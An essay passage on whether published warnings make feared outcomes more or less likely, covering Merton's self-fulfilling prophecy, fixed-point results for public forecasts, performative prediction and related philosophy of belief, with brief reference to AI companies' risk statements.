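# Do published warnings make the feared outcome more likely? Self-fulfilling and self-defeating statements about risk

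## What does it mean for a warning to change the outcome it warns about?

A warning is a statement that some harm may come, addressed to people who may be able to do something about it. Because they can act on what they read, publishing the warning can affect whether the harm occurs. A warning is self-defeating if publishing it makes the harm less likely, and self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the harm more likely. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what it described. Sociologists and philosophers have studied the same problem under other names, and computer scientists now call it performative prediction. It matters for companies that build advanced AI, because their public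 statements about its dangers reach rivals and governments as well as everyone else.

Two old stories mark the extremes. In the Hebrew Bible's Book of Jonah, God orders the prophet to announce that the city of Nineveh will be destroyed. Jonah runs away because he suspects that the inhabitants will repent and God will spare them. When he finally warns them that the city has forty days left, they do repent, God spares Nineveh, and Jonah is angry.

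*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948), illustrates the opposite case with an invented bank. In 1932, a rumour spreads that the flourishing Last National Bank is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps all its deposits in cash, so each withdrawal leaves less for the people still waiting. The queue grows and the bank fails. Merton adds that it would have survived for many years without the rumour. He also thought that different rules would have prevented the run. American bank suspensions averaged 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929, and 28 a year in the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits, though other banking laws introduced at about the same time also contributed to the fall.

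### Why the warning need not be false

In Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, people start with a false belief about their situation, the belief leads them to behave in a new way, and the new behaviour makes the belief true. It matters to Merton that the belief starts out false, because the prophet can later point to the outcome, such as a ruined bank, as proof that he was right from the start, which prolongs what Merton calls a "reign of error". He mentioned the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

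Requiring the initial belief to be false excludes some warnings that help cause what they warn about. Suppose the bank had been shaky, with a one-in-five chance of failing that year, and a newspaper had accurately reported this. If the report then started a run, publication would have caused the damage even though nobody began with a false belief.

It is also often impossible to say what was true beforehand. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. Whether the crowd was peaceable before the attack may have no clear answer, so it is better to ask whether it would have dispersed quietly if the police had held off. Biggs therefore allows the initial belief to be false or merely arbitrary, and asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome.

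He still requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on, taking their belief to reflect facts that it actually created. Driving on the left in Britain fails this test, since every driver knows why the others do it. But warnings can do harm even when nobody misunderstands the situation. A depositor who knows that the bank is sound, and that only the queue endangers it, still has a good reason to withdraw money early.

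The philosopher Karl Popper used the name "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event predicted, whether it promotes the event or prevents it (quoted in Solomon and Golo, 2014, *How do life, economy and other complex systems escape the heat death?*). In the Greek legend, an oracle warns King Laius that his son will kill him. Laius abandons the baby, who grows up without knowing his father and later kills him in a quarrel. Popper explains in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, that he chose the name because the oracle had helped to bring about what it foretold. For a time he thought that the effect separated the social sciences from the natural ones. Merton thought so too, since forecasts of the return of Halley's comet do not move the comet. Popper changed his mind because expectations also help to produce what they anticipate in biology. The latest contribution to that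 dispute, *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026), ties the effect to agents, meaning anything that acts on beliefs in pursuit of goals, and holds that these agents happen to be human but need not be.

### The warning effect

The size and direction of the influence can go into a single number, the *warning effect*:

warning effect = (probability of the harm with publication) − (probability of the harm without it)

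A positive warning effect means the warning is self-fulfilling, and a negative one means it is self-defeating. Suppose a town has a 30 per cent chance of flooding this winter without a warning, and a 10 per cent chance if an engineer's report gets people to clear the drains. The report has a warning effect of minus 20 percentage points, though the town may still flood.

The closest published precedent for this definition is in Kopec (2011), *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*. The following election shows why he used probability. Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten tosses favour Jones, a chance of one in 1,024. Then an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had planned to stay at home vote for Jones. Now Jones loses only if all ten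 tosses favour Smith. The broadcast has raised the probability of a Jones victory from about 0.1 per cent to about 99.9 per cent. Jones could still lose, so an older definition, which required publication to be sufficient for the outcome, would have excluded this case. Kopec also does not count a prediction as self-fulfilling if the event would have happened anyway.

The probability of the outcome with the warning and the probability without it are both for the same town in the same winter. Comparing towns that received flood warnings with towns that did not would be misleading, because engineers warn the towns in most danger. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a machine-learning paper, treats the release of a predictive model as an intervention in the sense of causal inference, meaning an action whose effect must be separated from whatever prompted it.

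A warning is either published or not, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. Experimenters get around this with random assignment. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes the best-known attempt, in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified certain pupils who were about to "bloom". They had actually picked about a fifth of the children at random, so the rest showed roughly what would have happened with no prediction. Eight months later, the named children had gained significantly more in IQ than the others. Nobody can assign wars or bank panics at random, so for most important warnings researchers can only estimate what would have happened without publication.

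The estimate also depends on what one compares. Kopec rightly ties the effect to a particular mode of dissemination, since the same sentence may calm things in a letter to a regulator and start a panic on the evening news. The alternative to publication may be silence or that letter. The comparison must also measure actual harm rather than recorded harm. When software predicts a lot of crime in a district, the police send extra patrols, which record more crime, so the records match the forecast even if the number of offences has not changed.

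Harel objects to definitions as broad as this. In one of his counterexamples, a scholar forecasts how many papers will appear in a group of open journals, deliberately makes the number one too high, and then publishes the forecast in one of those journals, which makes it correct. Publication changed the outcome, but nobody reacted to the content. Harel would count only changes that happen because an agent believes the prediction. That restriction is reasonable for his purpose, which is to find out how such reactions affect scientific theories, but it excludes too much for warnings, because a reader who thinks the danger is wildly exaggerated can still learn from the warning how to cause it.

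### Being right and doing harm

Whether a warning came true is one question, and whether it raised the risk is another. All four combinations are possible:

| | Publication raised the risk | Publication lowered the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm came** | A rumour of insolvency ruins a sound bank | A flood warning gets a town to raise its levee, and the river tops it anyway |
| **The harm did not come** | Two countries hear that war is inevitable and arm against each other, but a late settlement keeps the peace | Nineveh repents and survives |

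Onlookers can see whether the feared outcome happened (the row) but not whether it would have happened without the warning (the column), so they tend to praise or blame a forecaster by the row. This is badly misleading in the top left corner, where the warning brought about the outcome. *Making a Murderer*, by Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, describes a defendant who is sent to prison because a risk-assessment tool gives a high risk of reoffending. Prison is the main cause of the defendant's later crimes, yet the tool's prediction counts as a success. In the bottom right corner, where the warning prevented the outcome, the forecaster is unfairly blamed. A stock example among philosophers, which Harel takes from a 1963 article by Roger Buck, is the economist who predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and put their land to other uses, so the glut never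 comes and the economist looks foolish.

When publishing a forecast can affect the outcome, the forecast's accuracy is an unreliable guide even to whether the theory behind it was any good. Kopec shows this with an electorate of three, A, B and C, who choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesises that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps quiet, B and C each toss a coin to decide their vote. X then wins with probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false and A votes for Y. A victory for X is therefore three times as likely if the hypothesis is true, which makes it evidence for the hypothesis. Now suppose the analyst announces the prediction and this persuades B to vote for X. X is certain to win if the hypothesis is true and has an even chance if it is false, so the ratio drops to two and the same victory is weaker evidence.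 Kopec varies the voters' reactions and gets a ratio of four in one version and three quarters in another, where a successful prediction counts against the hypothesis. If publication makes the event certain whether or not the theory is true, the ratio is one and the outcome is not evidence either way.

### Forecasts, threats and policies

People use the word "warning" for several kinds of statement. Suppose a town's reservoir is falling. A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, such as that the reservoir will be dry by August. A *conditional forecast* is a statement of what will happen under each course of action, such as that the reservoir will be dry by August if households keep watering their lawns, but will last until the autumn rain if they stop. In a *threat*, the speaker controls the harm and says they will inflict it unless the listener gives way, as when the water company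 tells a golf club that it will cut off the supply if the sprinklers stay on. A *commitment* binds the speaker's future conduct and may be good news, as when the company promises to keep the hospital supplied whatever happens. A *policy statement* sets out how an organisation means to act across a range of circumstances, such as that the company will ration water in every district once the reservoir falls below a third of its capacity.

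Readers have different reasons to believe forecasts and threats. A forecaster needs evidence, while someone who makes a threat needs the power to carry it out and must give others some reason to think it will happen. A conditional forecast is not refuted when people heed it and prevent the outcome. Had Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall unless it repented, nobody could have called him wrong when the city repented and survived. His actual forecast contained no condition, but the people of Nineveh supplied one. They reasonably responded to it as a threat, since the God who had sent the message would also be the one to destroy the city.

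A policy statement can also refer to itself. Merton observed that public predictions become "an integral part of the situation", and a policy is a plan for dealing with a situation. Suppose an AI company announces that it will hold back a dangerous system for as long as its competitors hold back theirs, but that it expects them to press on. The competitors now have a reason to wait, because the company would wait too, but also a reason to hurry, because it does not expect to wait. Their decision becomes part of the circumstances in which the policy applies, so the company must allow for the effect of its own description to describe those circumstances correctly. The water company has the same difficulty on a smaller scale if news of the one-third rule prompts every household to fill the bath and so brings the reservoir down to a third. Morgenstern thought this kind of circularity made economic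 forecasting impossible, although, as *Performative Prediction* relates, later scholars argued that a forecast can in principle match the outcome it causes.

### How a warning acts

Most warnings have no effect until somebody believes them. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* separates two steps: an audience has to treat the prediction as credible, and then has to use it. People may find a prediction credible for reasons that have little to do with evidence. It can be enough that the speaker has a reputation, that other people already rely on the prediction, or that no other prediction is available.

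A warning can affect what happens in several ways. It can prompt precautions, when readers act to remove the danger or get out of its path. It can prompt a rush, when readers who expect the harm hurry to protect themselves and make it worse. Merton's depositors do this, as do two nations that both think war is inevitable and stockpile arms to prepare for it. A warning can also show someone who would not have thought of it that a harmful act is possible, or how to carry it out. Finally, it can change the speaker's credibility, so that readers give more or less weight to the next warning from the same source.

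A single publication may affect different readers in several of these ways at once. When a locksmith publishes a flaw in a common lock, some owners replace the lock and some burglars learn to open it. Whether the warning makes burglary more or less likely depends largely on which group acts faster.

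## Can a forecast still be correct after everyone has read it?

Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis on economic forecasting that a forecast cannot still be correct after everyone has read it. A forecaster can try to allow for readers' reactions, but readers will then react to the corrected forecast. Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train and can either ride to Dover or get off at a station on the way. If Moriarty expects to catch him in Dover, Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work this out as well, so perhaps Holmes should stay on the train, and the reasoning never ends. According to Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction*, Morgenstern thought the same problem affected predictions about society in general.

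The argument gives good reason to think that the first forecast will fail and that the obvious corrections may fail too, but it does not show that every possible forecast would fail.

### The replies of 1954

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) looked for a forecast of a market price that would still be correct after it was published. They distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because the forecaster keeps it secret, from a public one, which people can act on.

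The economist who predicts a glut of wheat can still be right after every grower has read the forecast. Suppose growers expect $10 a bushel and, without a forecast, will plant so much that the price drops to $4. Suppose also that for every dollar they lower their expectations, they plant less, which raises the eventual price by 50 cents. A forecast of $4 is correct only if it goes unpublished. Once growers read it, they expect $6 less and cut back, and the price ends up at $7. But if the economist publishes a forecast of $6, growers expect $4 less, and the price rises from $4 to $6, as predicted.

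Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections in a paper published the same year. A published poll can produce a bandwagon effect, in which voters switch to the leader, or an underdog effect, in which they switch to the candidate who is behind. Simon argued that in either case, some published figure would still match the result after voters reacted to it. The size of these effects in real elections is a separate question.

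The general result uses a *reaction function*, R(p), which gives the true probability of the harm once readers believe it to be p. A forecast p is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that R(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of R. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one self-consistent forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in belief never makes the risk jump.

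For a single probability the proof is short. Let g(p) = R(p) − p, the true risk minus the published one. At p = 0 this equals R(0), which cannot be negative because it is a probability. At p = 1 it equals R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. If g is continuous, then by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero for some p from 0 to 1, and at that p, R(p) = p. Simon made the argument with a drawing. Any curve drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the diagonal from bottom left to top right, though possibly only at a corner. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

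### Two accurate warnings with opposite effects

A self-consistent warning is accurate, but it may still do harm. Suppose an island's petrol stations may run dry this week. Drivers who expect a shortage fill up early, which adds to the risk, and the reaction function is R(p) = 0.10 + 0.5p. In a river town, by contrast, people who expect a flood clear the drains and stack sandbags, which reduces the risk, and the function is R(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p.

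Setting R(p) = p gives a self-consistent forecast of 0.20 in both places. Suppose that before the forecasts came out, readers in both places put the risk at 4 per cent. The true risk was then 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 12 per cent, on the island and 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.04, or 28 per cent, in the town. Publication moves both to 20 per cent. The two forecasts are equally accurate, but the petrol warning raises the risk by 8 percentage points and the flood warning lowers it by 8.

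The effects reverse if readers previously expected a higher risk. The table shows what happens when the forecaster publishes a figure of 20 per cent to people who previously put the risk at 4 or 40 per cent.

| | Readers believed 4% | Readers believed 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **Petrol shortage** | risk goes from 12% to 20% | risk goes from 30% to 20% |
| **Flood** | risk goes from 28% to 20% | risk goes from 10% to 20% |

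In the right-hand column, the "warning" is a reassurance. Drivers who were about to empty the pumps calm down, and townspeople who were about to stack sandbags go home. When the reaction function is linear, the warning effect equals its slope multiplied by the change in what readers believe. The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether fear increases or reduces the danger, and on whether publication makes people more or less afraid.

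Hospitals use forecasts that can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of medical software. One estimates how likely a patient is to return to hospital soon after discharge, and a high estimate can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient well. The other estimates how likely a patient is to die, and a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

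Machine-learning papers sometimes use "self-fulfilling" in a different sense. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a forecast that causes itself to be correct, and a self-defeating one as a forecast that causes itself to be incorrect. By that definition, the warning of a 20 per cent flood risk is self-fulfilling even if it made the flood less likely, because the risk moves to exactly the published figure.

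### Several correct forecasts, or none

Depositors at a bank may ignore mild rumours and panic at serious ones. Suppose the bank's chance of failing is 10 per cent as long as depositors put it at 30 per cent or less. As their estimate rises from 30 to 70 per cent, the true risk rises in a straight line from 10 to 90 per cent, following R(p) = 2p − 0.5. For estimates above 70 per cent, the true risk stays at 90. This bank has three self-consistent forecasts: 10, 50 and 90 per cent.

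The middle one, 50 per cent, is unstable. If depositors believe the risk is 52 per cent instead of 50, the true risk is 54. If a newspaper then reports 54, the risk becomes 58, and further updates take it to 66, 82 and finally 90. If depositors start from 48 per cent, the same process lowers the risk to 46, 42, 34, 18 and finally 10. A small error near 10 or 90 per cent does not grow, because R is flat there and the next accurate report corrects it.

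Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the usual trouble with self-consistent forecasts is that there are too many of them. He imagines a founder who asks a forecasting system about her startup's chance of success, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 0.1 would be correct once they had read it, and so would 0.9 or 0.8, though 0.8 only precariously. Accuracy alone cannot settle which answer to give, so a forecaster who picks one is also choosing the startup's chance of success.

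"Usual" may be too strong for warnings. Between any two self-consistent forecasts, the actual risk R has to rise by exactly as much as the published forecast p, so over some part of that range fear must increase the risk by at least as much as the forecast increases. If fear only prompts precautions, as in the river town, R never rises with p, and there can be at most one self-consistent forecast.

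Precautions can cause the opposite problem, where no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose a health ministry sends vaccine to a province only if the published chance of an epidemic is at least 50 per cent. The true chance is 80 per cent without the vaccine and 10 per cent with it. Any forecast below 50 per cent is too low, and any forecast of 50 per cent or more is too high. The theorem does not apply because R jumps at 50 per cent. Holmes's escape has the same structure. If a newspaper publishes the odds that he will ride to Dover, and he always chooses the option with the lower published odds, no published odds can be right.

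The most accurate single figure the forecaster can give the ministry is just under 50 per cent. At that figure the ministry does not send the vaccine, so the chance of an epidemic in the province is 80 per cent and the forecast is about 30 points too low. A forecast of exactly 50 per cent is less accurate, but it gets the vaccine sent, which lowers the chance to 10 per cent and makes the forecast 40 points too high. The forecaster could avoid the dilemma by giving a conditional forecast of 80 per cent without the vaccine and 10 per cent with it.

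A sharp threshold like this one often becomes a gradual change when many people decide separately. If each district orders its own vaccine, and the districts' thresholds are spread evenly between 40 and 60 per cent, the risk to the province might fall in a straight line from 80 to 10 per cent over that range. R is then continuous, and a self-consistent forecast exists at about 49 per cent. But it is hard to find by trial and error. A forecaster who starts at 50 and keeps publishing the latest true risk will announce 45, then 62.5, then 10, and then alternate between 80 and 10 for ever. Publishing the self-consistent forecast would also leave the risk at about 49 per cent, while a forecast of 60 would cut it to 10.

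The theorem also has limits in richer settings. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### What the forecaster has to know

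Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction. Anyone who can work out what would happen if the forecast stayed private can, in principle, adjust it for the effects of publication. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this adjustment requires knowing the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that the correct forecast differs with each degree of belief.

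Suppose readers on the island and in the river town previously put the risk at 4 per cent, and move only halfway towards any figure they see in print. If the forecaster publishes 20 per cent, they end up believing 12. The true risk is then 16 per cent for the petrol shortage and 24 per cent for the flood, so both forecasts are wrong. The correct forecasts for these readers are about 14.7 per cent for the shortage and 23.2 per cent for the flood. A forecaster could not work out either figure without knowing how sceptical the readers were, however well he or she understood petrol supplies or rivers.

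Palacio-Vera also asks what happens if forecasters do not know how far people will believe them but people learn from their own mistakes. The answer depends on how people respond to one another. Drivers choosing between two roads, for example, want the one that others avoid. If they correct only part of their error each day, traffic settles into a pattern that depends on the roads and the drivers' preferences. A forecast of that pattern eventually proves right, even if few drivers believed it at first. If drivers correct the whole error every day, they all switch roads together and the jam moves back and forth between the two.

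Bank depositors want to do what other depositors do. In Palacio-Vera's model, any forecast about such a group comes true if its members fully believe it, even if the forecaster had no grounds for it. If they only partly believe it, the public forecast is again wrong. Suppose a forecaster announces that seven eighths of the group will cooperate, knowing that the real figure will be half of whatever they announce. The announcement is false, but the forecaster's private prediction of seven sixteenths is correct. Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion fits the drivers reasonably well, but with the depositors the harder problem is getting them to believe the forecast.

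### Learning from the forecast's own effects

Forecasters seldom know R, but they can often observe what happens and try again. Companies do this when they retrain a predictive model by fitting it again to recent data. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt analysed this practice in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank's model predicts a high risk of default for a loan applicant, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains the model on its new customers, the predictions change, the interest rates change with them, and the data shift again.

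The paper calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best available model for the data that appear once it is in use. Retraining a stable model on those data does not change it. When the model is a single probability and the forecaster measures error by squaring the gap between forecast and outcome, "stable" means the same as "self-consistent".

Retraining leads to the stable forecast both on the island and in the river town. Suppose readers start out believing the risk is 4 per cent, and each week the forecaster measures the true risk and publishes it. On the island the forecasts are 12, 16, 18, 19 and so on. In the town they are 28, 16, 22, 19, 20.5 and so on, alternating above and below 20. Each round halves the distance to 20 per cent in both places, because the slope of R has an absolute value of one half.

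The paper's main theorem generalises this to models with many parameters, using three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The paper measures the shift by how much probability has to move and how far.
- β limits how abruptly the slope of the error measure can change.
- γ is the least curvature of the error measure, and so reflects how decisively the data favour the best model over near misses.

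Retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For a single probability with squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that the slope of R never exceeds some fixed number below 1 in size. The panicky bank does not meet this condition, because its R has a slope of 2 in the middle. Retraining still settles in that case, but at 10 or 90 per cent depending on where it starts. The paper proves that if any one of its assumptions fails, retraining can go on for ever without settling. One of its examples has the same form as Holmes's escape, with forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0.

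The theorem also assumes that people have no memory. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the environment in the basic framework responds to each model as if it were the first one anybody had used. This may be tolerable for loan applicants who each deal with the bank once, but it is doubtful for public warnings, since townspeople who have stacked sandbags against three floods that never came may ignore the fourth warning.

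A stable forecast need not be the one with the smallest error. The paper calls a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected error once its own influence on the data counts. In a simplified version of its example, a biased coin has a 70 per cent chance of landing heads when the published forecast is 50 per cent, and that chance rises by 2 points for every 10 points added to the forecast. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, which is exactly right once published and has an expected squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3 per cent raises the true chance to only 76.7 per cent, so it is wrong by almost 7 points. Yet its expected squared error is lower, at about 0.183, because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

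Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey therefore distinguishes *learning*, or fitting the world as it is, from *steering*, or moving the world to where prediction is easier. The same scoring rule would reward the petrol forecaster for steering. Publishing the self-consistent 20 per cent gives an expected squared error of 0.16. Publishing zero lowers the true risk to 10 per cent and the expected error to 0.10, so the false forecast scores better and also happens to make the shortage less likely. At the panicky bank, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent both have an expected error of 0.09, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would have no reason to prefer 10 per cent.

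When people react only weakly, stable and optimal forecasts differ little. The 2020 paper proves that, for a well-behaved error measure, the distance between them is at most proportional to ε. When reactions are strong, the choice between them matters a great deal, and the optimal forecast is much harder to identify. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that anyone can check whether a model is stable by looking at the data it produces, but checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each judged on the data it would have produced.

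### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Retraining cannot help the ministry's forecaster, because there is no stable forecast to find. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) lets the forecaster choose among several figures at random. He also requires only that forecasts be *calibrated*, which is weaker than requiring each one to be self-consistent. Calibration means, for example, that the event happens about 30 per cent of the times the forecaster says 30 per cent. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however people react to them. He also obtained a stronger property, multicalibration, which requires the forecasts to be right on average within many different groups of people as well.

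Unlike earlier results, Perdomo's does not require R to be continuous or gentle. This is an advance because thresholds are common in practice. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed line.

In one of his methods, roughly, the forecaster begins each round by comparing earlier forecasts with their outcomes. If outcomes have exceeded the forecasts even among forecasts close to 1, the next forecast is 1. If they have fallen short even among forecasts close to 0, the next forecast is 0. Otherwise, past errors on similar forecasts cancel out at some figure in between, and the forecaster publishes that figure. After many rounds, the forecaster picks an earlier round at random and uses its prediction rule. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many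 rounds.

With a solution of this kind, the ministry would mix forecasts of 49.9 per cent with forecasts of 50. If four out of every seven forecasts are the lower figure, an epidemic follows half the time, which matches the average forecast. But the match depends on treating 49.9 and 50 per cent as the same forecast, because an epidemic follows 80 per cent of the lower forecasts and 10 per cent of the higher ones. The province would also have five times as many epidemics as it would if the ministry always forecast 50 per cent, which would keep the risk at 10 per cent.

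Perdomo makes a similar point with an example. Suppose an event's true probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast can then match the true probability. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50 per cent and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts barely vary and explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast could do here. Always forecasting 0 per cent would make the event happen 1 per cent of the time, and always forecasting 100 per cent would make it happen 99 per cent of the time. In both cases the expected squared error would be 0.01.

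Perdomo concludes that good forecasts in such situations have to influence what happens as well as match it. If the event is a disaster, however, one of the two best forecasts in his example nearly rules it out and the other nearly guarantees it, yet both score equally well on squared error. Perdomo notes that a forecaster can instead use a measure that rewards particular outcomes, but then somebody has to decide which outcomes to reward.

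The guarantee also depends on repetition. A hospital or school district makes thousands of similar predictions and can learn how people respond to them. Someone warning of a particular war or an unbuilt technology gets one attempt, and has to estimate how people will respond before seeing any response.

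## What should one believe and forecast when the forecast changes the answer?

The panicky bank in the previous section had three self-consistent forecasts of its chance of failing: 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Someone who knew everything about the bank's loans, its cash and how easily its depositors panic still could not tell from those facts which figure was right, because each would be right if depositors believed it. Philosophers disagree about what a person in that position may believe. A forecaster has a further problem, because publishing a figure affects which belief comes true.

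### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

The American philosopher William James thought that people in such cases are entitled to believe what they hope. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, an essay collected in 1897, he imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap. The climber has never tried such a jump and has no evidence that he can do it. If he is confident, he will probably land safely, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate, jump badly and fall. James concludes that it is wise for the climber to believe he will succeed, because he needs that belief to succeed.

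This is good advice for staying alive, but it does not show that the belief is accurate. Suppose the climber's chance of landing safely is 20 per cent if he is sure he will fall, 80 per cent if he is sure he will succeed, and rises steadily in between. The only belief that matches the chance it produces is then 50 per cent. A climber who is certain of success is overconfident by 20 points, but he is more likely to survive than one who judges his chances correctly. James's argument therefore gives the climber a practical reason to be overconfident. His certainty would also be accurate only if it guaranteed a safe landing.

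In *The Will to Believe* (1896), James describes how a few bandits can rob a whole train of brave passengers, because the bandits count on one another while each passenger fears being shot before anyone else stands up. If every passenger believed that the others would rise, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. But a passenger who is alone in believing this will be wrong, and will probably be shot if he stands up. He needs evidence about what the other passengers believe, which the hopefulness of his own belief does not provide.

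David Velleman, another American philosopher, went further in his 1989 article *Epistemic Freedom*, arguing that an intention is a kind of belief. To intend to have soup for lunch is to believe that one will have soup as a result of that very belief. Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV* describe an odd consequence, which is that a person can sometimes affirm any of several incompatible statements and be right whichever one she affirms. The diner may say that she will have soup or that she will have salad, and she needs no evidence for either. One objection is that she has no grounds for the belief until she has formed it, so she must form it without justification. Velleman replies that people should follow evidence because it leads them to the truth, and the diner will reach the truth whichever she says.

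That defence is fairly convincing for lunch, which the diner controls. It does not work for an ordinary depositor, whose private opinion has almost no effect on the bank. If a queue is forming outside, the bank will probably fail, and she is not free to believe otherwise. An editor whose readers believe whatever the newspaper prints is more like the diner, but can choose only among figures that would come true if printed. The editor could not choose 60 per cent, for example, because printing it would make the real risk 70.

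Some philosophers hold the uniqueness thesis, that a body of evidence permits at most one rational attitude to a question. Matthew Kopec, whose election examples appeared earlier, used self-fulfilling beliefs to argue against it in *A Counterexample to the Uniqueness Thesis* (2015). The editor's case has the same form, because with the same evidence about the bank, the editor could believe the risk is 10 per cent or 90 per cent, publish that belief, and be accurate either way.

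A defender of the thesis can reply that the editor's evidence changes as soon as the belief exists. An editor who has settled on 90 per cent, and knows that readers will follow, has strong evidence for 90 and none for 10. This reply preserves the thesis as a test of beliefs that people already hold, but an undecided editor still can't use it to choose a figure. Recommending 50 per cent as a neutral compromise doesn't help either, since 50 is also one of the three self-consistent figures and has no better support than the other two. Kopec's counterexample therefore seems to succeed, but within narrow limits, because most disputes are about things like the quality of the bank's loans, which do not depend on what anyone thinks of them.

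An editor choosing between 10 and 90 per cent needs a reason other than accuracy, and the obvious one is that it would be better if the bank survived. A later section covers the ethical question of how much weight such reasons should have in decisions about publishing.

### Buying true beliefs with a false one

The editor never has to believe anything false. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves asked what happens when one false belief would make many others true. In her best-known example, Emily walks through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a one-half chance of coming out. If she manages to be certain that no child is there, all ten will come out.

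Suppose that Emily cares only about accuracy and measures it by squared error. If she believes that the child she sees is there, she is exactly right about that child and off by one half about each of the other ten, for a total error of 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she denies what she sees and expects all ten others to come out, she is completely wrong about the first child and exactly right about the ten, for a total of 1. The false belief therefore makes her more accurate overall. Greaves took this as a serious problem for the view that rational beliefs are those that best promote accuracy, because denying the child in front of her seems plainly irrational.

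Joyce and Weatherson (2019) reply in *Accuracy and the Imps* that she has left most of Emily's errors out of the total. Emily also has beliefs about combinations of children. If she takes the bribe, she is certain that the first summerhouse child will come out while the grass stays empty, and she is wrong about that too. The eleven children can be indoors or out in 2,048 combinations. When they score Emily's probabilities for all of these, the total squared error is just under 1 if she believes what she sees and 2 if she takes the bribe.

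Their point also applies to ordinary forecasts. Ankita expects one storm this week, with a 75 per cent chance that it comes on Wednesday and 25 per cent on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score each day separately, Bojan's total squared error is 1 and Ankita's is 1.125, so Bojan scores better, although only Ankita foresaw a storm. If we instead score three possibilities (a storm on Wednesday, a storm on Thursday, no storm), Ankita's error is still 1.125 but Bojan's is 2.

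Joyce and Weatherson admit that their reply does not cover every bribe. If Emily could learn ten things for certain just by lowering her confidence in another from a half to a quarter, the trade might well improve her accuracy however she measured it. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein (2017) go further and hold that for any measure of accuracy, someone can construct a case in which taking the bribe improves accuracy.

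Konek and Levinstein therefore question whether Emily should judge beliefs by their effects. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has bought the wrong thing. If the detective then writes "butter", her notes are wrong, and she should correct them rather than swap the margarine. Konek and Levinstein compare beliefs to the detective's notes. Making herself believe that there is no child would be an effective *action* if Emily wanted as much accuracy as possible, but the resulting *belief* would be irrational because she would know that it did not fit the world.

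This is the better answer for private beliefs, since it explains what is wrong with the bribe, however large. But it doesn't settle whether the editor should believe 10 or 90 per cent, because either belief would be accurate once readers shared it. And publishing a forecast is an action, so its effects matter. A forecaster paid for accuracy is in Emily's position, with money taking the place of the children.

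### When no answer is stable

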